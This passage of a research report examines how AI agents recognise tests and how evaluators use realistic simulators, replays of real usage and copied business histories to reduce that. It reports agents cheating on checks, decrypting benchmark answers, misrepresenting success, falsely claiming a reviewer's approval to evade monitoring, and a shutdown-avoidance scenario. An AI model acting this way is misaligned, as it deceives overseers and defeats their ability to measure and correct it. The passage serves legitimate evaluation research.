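All six of Hsu and Arnesen's models also did worse in tests than in comparable real use, whereas people usually fear that models will do better in tests. The gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what the test was about. For example, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a warning it would obey in real use. This mistake is easy to make in a test with an injected failure, because the agent can easily be unsure whether to fix the fault, report it or finish the task regardless.

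### Awareness and competence

Most of these experiments measure misconduct, and awareness of being tested could affect competence differently. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes a case in which this awareness raised a score on BrowseComp, which tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. In some runs, Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Answers obtained this way would not be evidence of research skill.

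Recognising a test could also help an agent recover from a fault without cheating. AGNI, for instance, keeps only changes that some agent has overcome, so an agent that recognises such a test has good reason to keep looking for a solution. In real use, a fault may have no solution, and trying one fix after another may do more harm than calling an engineer.

Suspecting a simulation might also lower an agent's competence score, if the agent puts less effort into a business it thinks is imaginary. Claude Fable 5.2's suspicions may have hurt its Vending-Bench 2 score this way, but its poor bargaining could equally be an ordinary weakness. The only way to tell is to run the same model with and without the suspicion.

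### More realistic simulators

One remedy is to make the simulation harder to recognise. Kissane and colleagues tried this with Petri, a program in which one language model invents a situation to test another. They gave Petri real instructions, tool descriptions and code from working software projects. A judge then compared a test transcript with a real one and had to pick which was real. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test transcript half the time.

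In these tests, Sonnet 4.5 had to fix a bug but could not pass the project's checks honestly. The judge chose the test 4.6% of the time with invented materials and 32.8% with real ones, yet the model cheated about as often in both versions. This is mildly reassuring about Sonnet 4.5, but Kissane and colleagues point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real.

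Real materials helped far less when the event itself looked staged. In another scenario, the model learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. Even with real materials, the judge almost never mistook this test for a real transcript. A more detailed and plausible story raised the rate of such mistakes to 15.0%, and adding real materials to that story raised it only to 19.3%. A plant simulator with perfect chemistry could also look staged if three pumps fail in one morning.

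### Test cases built from real usage

Evaluators can avoid staging much of a test by starting from a real event. Williams and colleagues take a real conversation with an older model, cut it off after one of the user's messages and have a new model write the next response. They publish nothing that identifies users. They count how often the new model misbehaves, use this to forecast its behaviour after release, and check the forecast once the model is released.

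The new responses look much more like ordinary use. On all three measures in the earlier table, GPT-5.2's rate of awareness in these replays was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate in real conversations. The replays also predicted the direction of changes in misbehaviour better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts. In the categories where Williams and colleagues could compare the two methods, the replays were right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts 54%, counting only kinds of misbehaviour whose real rate changed by at least half.

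The replays were less successful at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. The largest error was for using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of that error came from differences between the replay software and the real service. Without them, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5.

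An agent that uses tools is harder to replay, because its next command may need a file or website that has since changed. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' replies in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past replies and read-only access to online services. A judge comparing real and simulated continuations mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources. The researchers had tuned the simulator against that judge, so a different judge might do better.

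This method seems well suited to small equipment failures. The original sessions contain lost connections and broken services, which Williams and colleagues say often lead models to misbehave. Evaluators could collect the sessions with these failures and replay each one from just before the failure. The agent would then face a fault that arose naturally during someone's actual work.

Replaying recorded work can easily miss rare shocks. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Recorded work also can't contain a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. OpenAI has built tests from its own serious incidents and found that improving a model on them made it safer in later use, but it could build those tests only after the incidents had happened.

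Outside researchers also have trouble getting data, because OpenAI and other developers generally can't share private conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated their study with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. Because WildChat consists of chats, it is little help for testing an agent that runs a warehouse.

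### Field trials

In a field trial, agents have no simulation to recognise, and researchers can count misconduct directly. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%, for example by falsely claiming that a reviewer had approved their work.

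An agent deployed in the real world may still mistake it for a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, including some with people casually trying out the model and students asking for help with assignments. If an agent running a real shop made the same mistake and reasoned as Fable 5 did, a customer could go without a refund.

Field trials are also still hard to repeat. In the talk *Vending-Bench*, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson (2026) describes a trade-off between simulations, which models can recognise, and real-life tests, which nobody can reproduce.

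### Copying a real history into a simulator

Andon Labs is trying to avoid this dilemma by copying its real businesses. It saves everything an agent has done and seen up to a chosen moment, copies its environment, and simulates what happens next. The agent therefore starts the test with months of real emails, sales and mistakes in its records. Petersson reports that this greatly reduces simulation awareness, especially in the first few turns, but gives no figure.

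One test came from an internet radio station that Gemini ran. A listener asked for "Erika", a well-known marching song of the Wehrmacht, Nazi Germany's armed forces. Gemini played it and apologised on air after other listeners objected. To find out how often this mistake would happen, Andon Labs copied the station and replayed the request 25 times with each of four models.

| Model | Share of 25 replays in which it played the song |
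|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Over 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About half |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

With 25 replays, a model that scored zero could still have a true rate of up to about 11%. Gemini's true rate could be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%. The difference between Grok 4.3 and the two models that always refused is far too large to be chance. In some replays, Gemini noted the song's history and the need for care, then played it anyway, so a grader that rewarded cautious reasoning would have missed the mistake.

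The request suits this method because the model needs to make only one decision, and everything before it really happened. Evaluators can also use a copy to test failures that would be harmful in a real business. For example, they could simulate a fridge failure in a copy of the Stockholm café and see what the agent does.

When a test starts from a copy of a real situation, every repairer, supplier and customer the agent deals with from then on is simulated, and the agent would need days to deal with a broken fridge. If each simulated turn had a 2% chance of revealing the test, the agent would have noticed by the tenth turn in 18% of runs and by the hundredth in 87%. Evaluators could keep each test short and use a fresh copy for the next, but they would then see only the start of a recovery.

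A copied history can't make a shock less suspicious either. The agent may trust the café's records and still suspect a test when the fridge, the oven and the card reader all fail on the same day. The history may also come from a different model. When Claude takes over a copy of Gemini's station, it inherits Gemini's habits and playlists, and it may behave differently than it would at a station it had run from the start.

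Petersson demonstrated the method by copying the San Francisco store and asking the copy's agent whether it thought it was in a simulation. The agent replied that it was running a very real store. This is weak evidence that it didn't recognise the simulation, since GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly every test but rarely said so. A better measure of a copied agent's awareness would be to have a judge compare its transcripts with the real store's, as Kissane and colleagues did for coding.

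### Measuring the distortion

To find out whether awareness distorts results on failures and shocks, researchers need to vary the failure and the awareness separately. They could copy a real warehouse many times, break a conveyor in half of the copies, and add clear signs of a test to half of each group. The success rates might look like these invented ones:

| | Normal day | Conveyor fails | Adaptation gap |
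|---|---|---|---|
| No added signs of a test | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Clear signs of a test | 92% | 75% | 17 points |

The distortion is the difference between the two gaps, here 13 points. Awareness barely changes the score on a normal day in this example, so testing only ordinary tasks would wrongly suggest that awareness doesn't matter. If the two gaps were equal, awareness would not distort the measured adaptation, at least for that failure. The researchers should score misconduct separately, because an agent might restore deliveries faster by lying to a supplier.

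The experiment would need about 275 independent runs in each of the four groups, or 1,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point distortion. The researchers should also vary what the signs suggest about the test's purpose, since Hsu and Arnesen found that this mattered more than the fact of being tested.

If the agent already suspects that the copies without added signs are tests, the two gaps could match even though both are wrong. The researchers would therefore also need a sample of real, minor failures, such as a lost connection or a late delivery. They could replay each failure with the model that originally handled it and compare its behaviour in the replay with what it did at the time.
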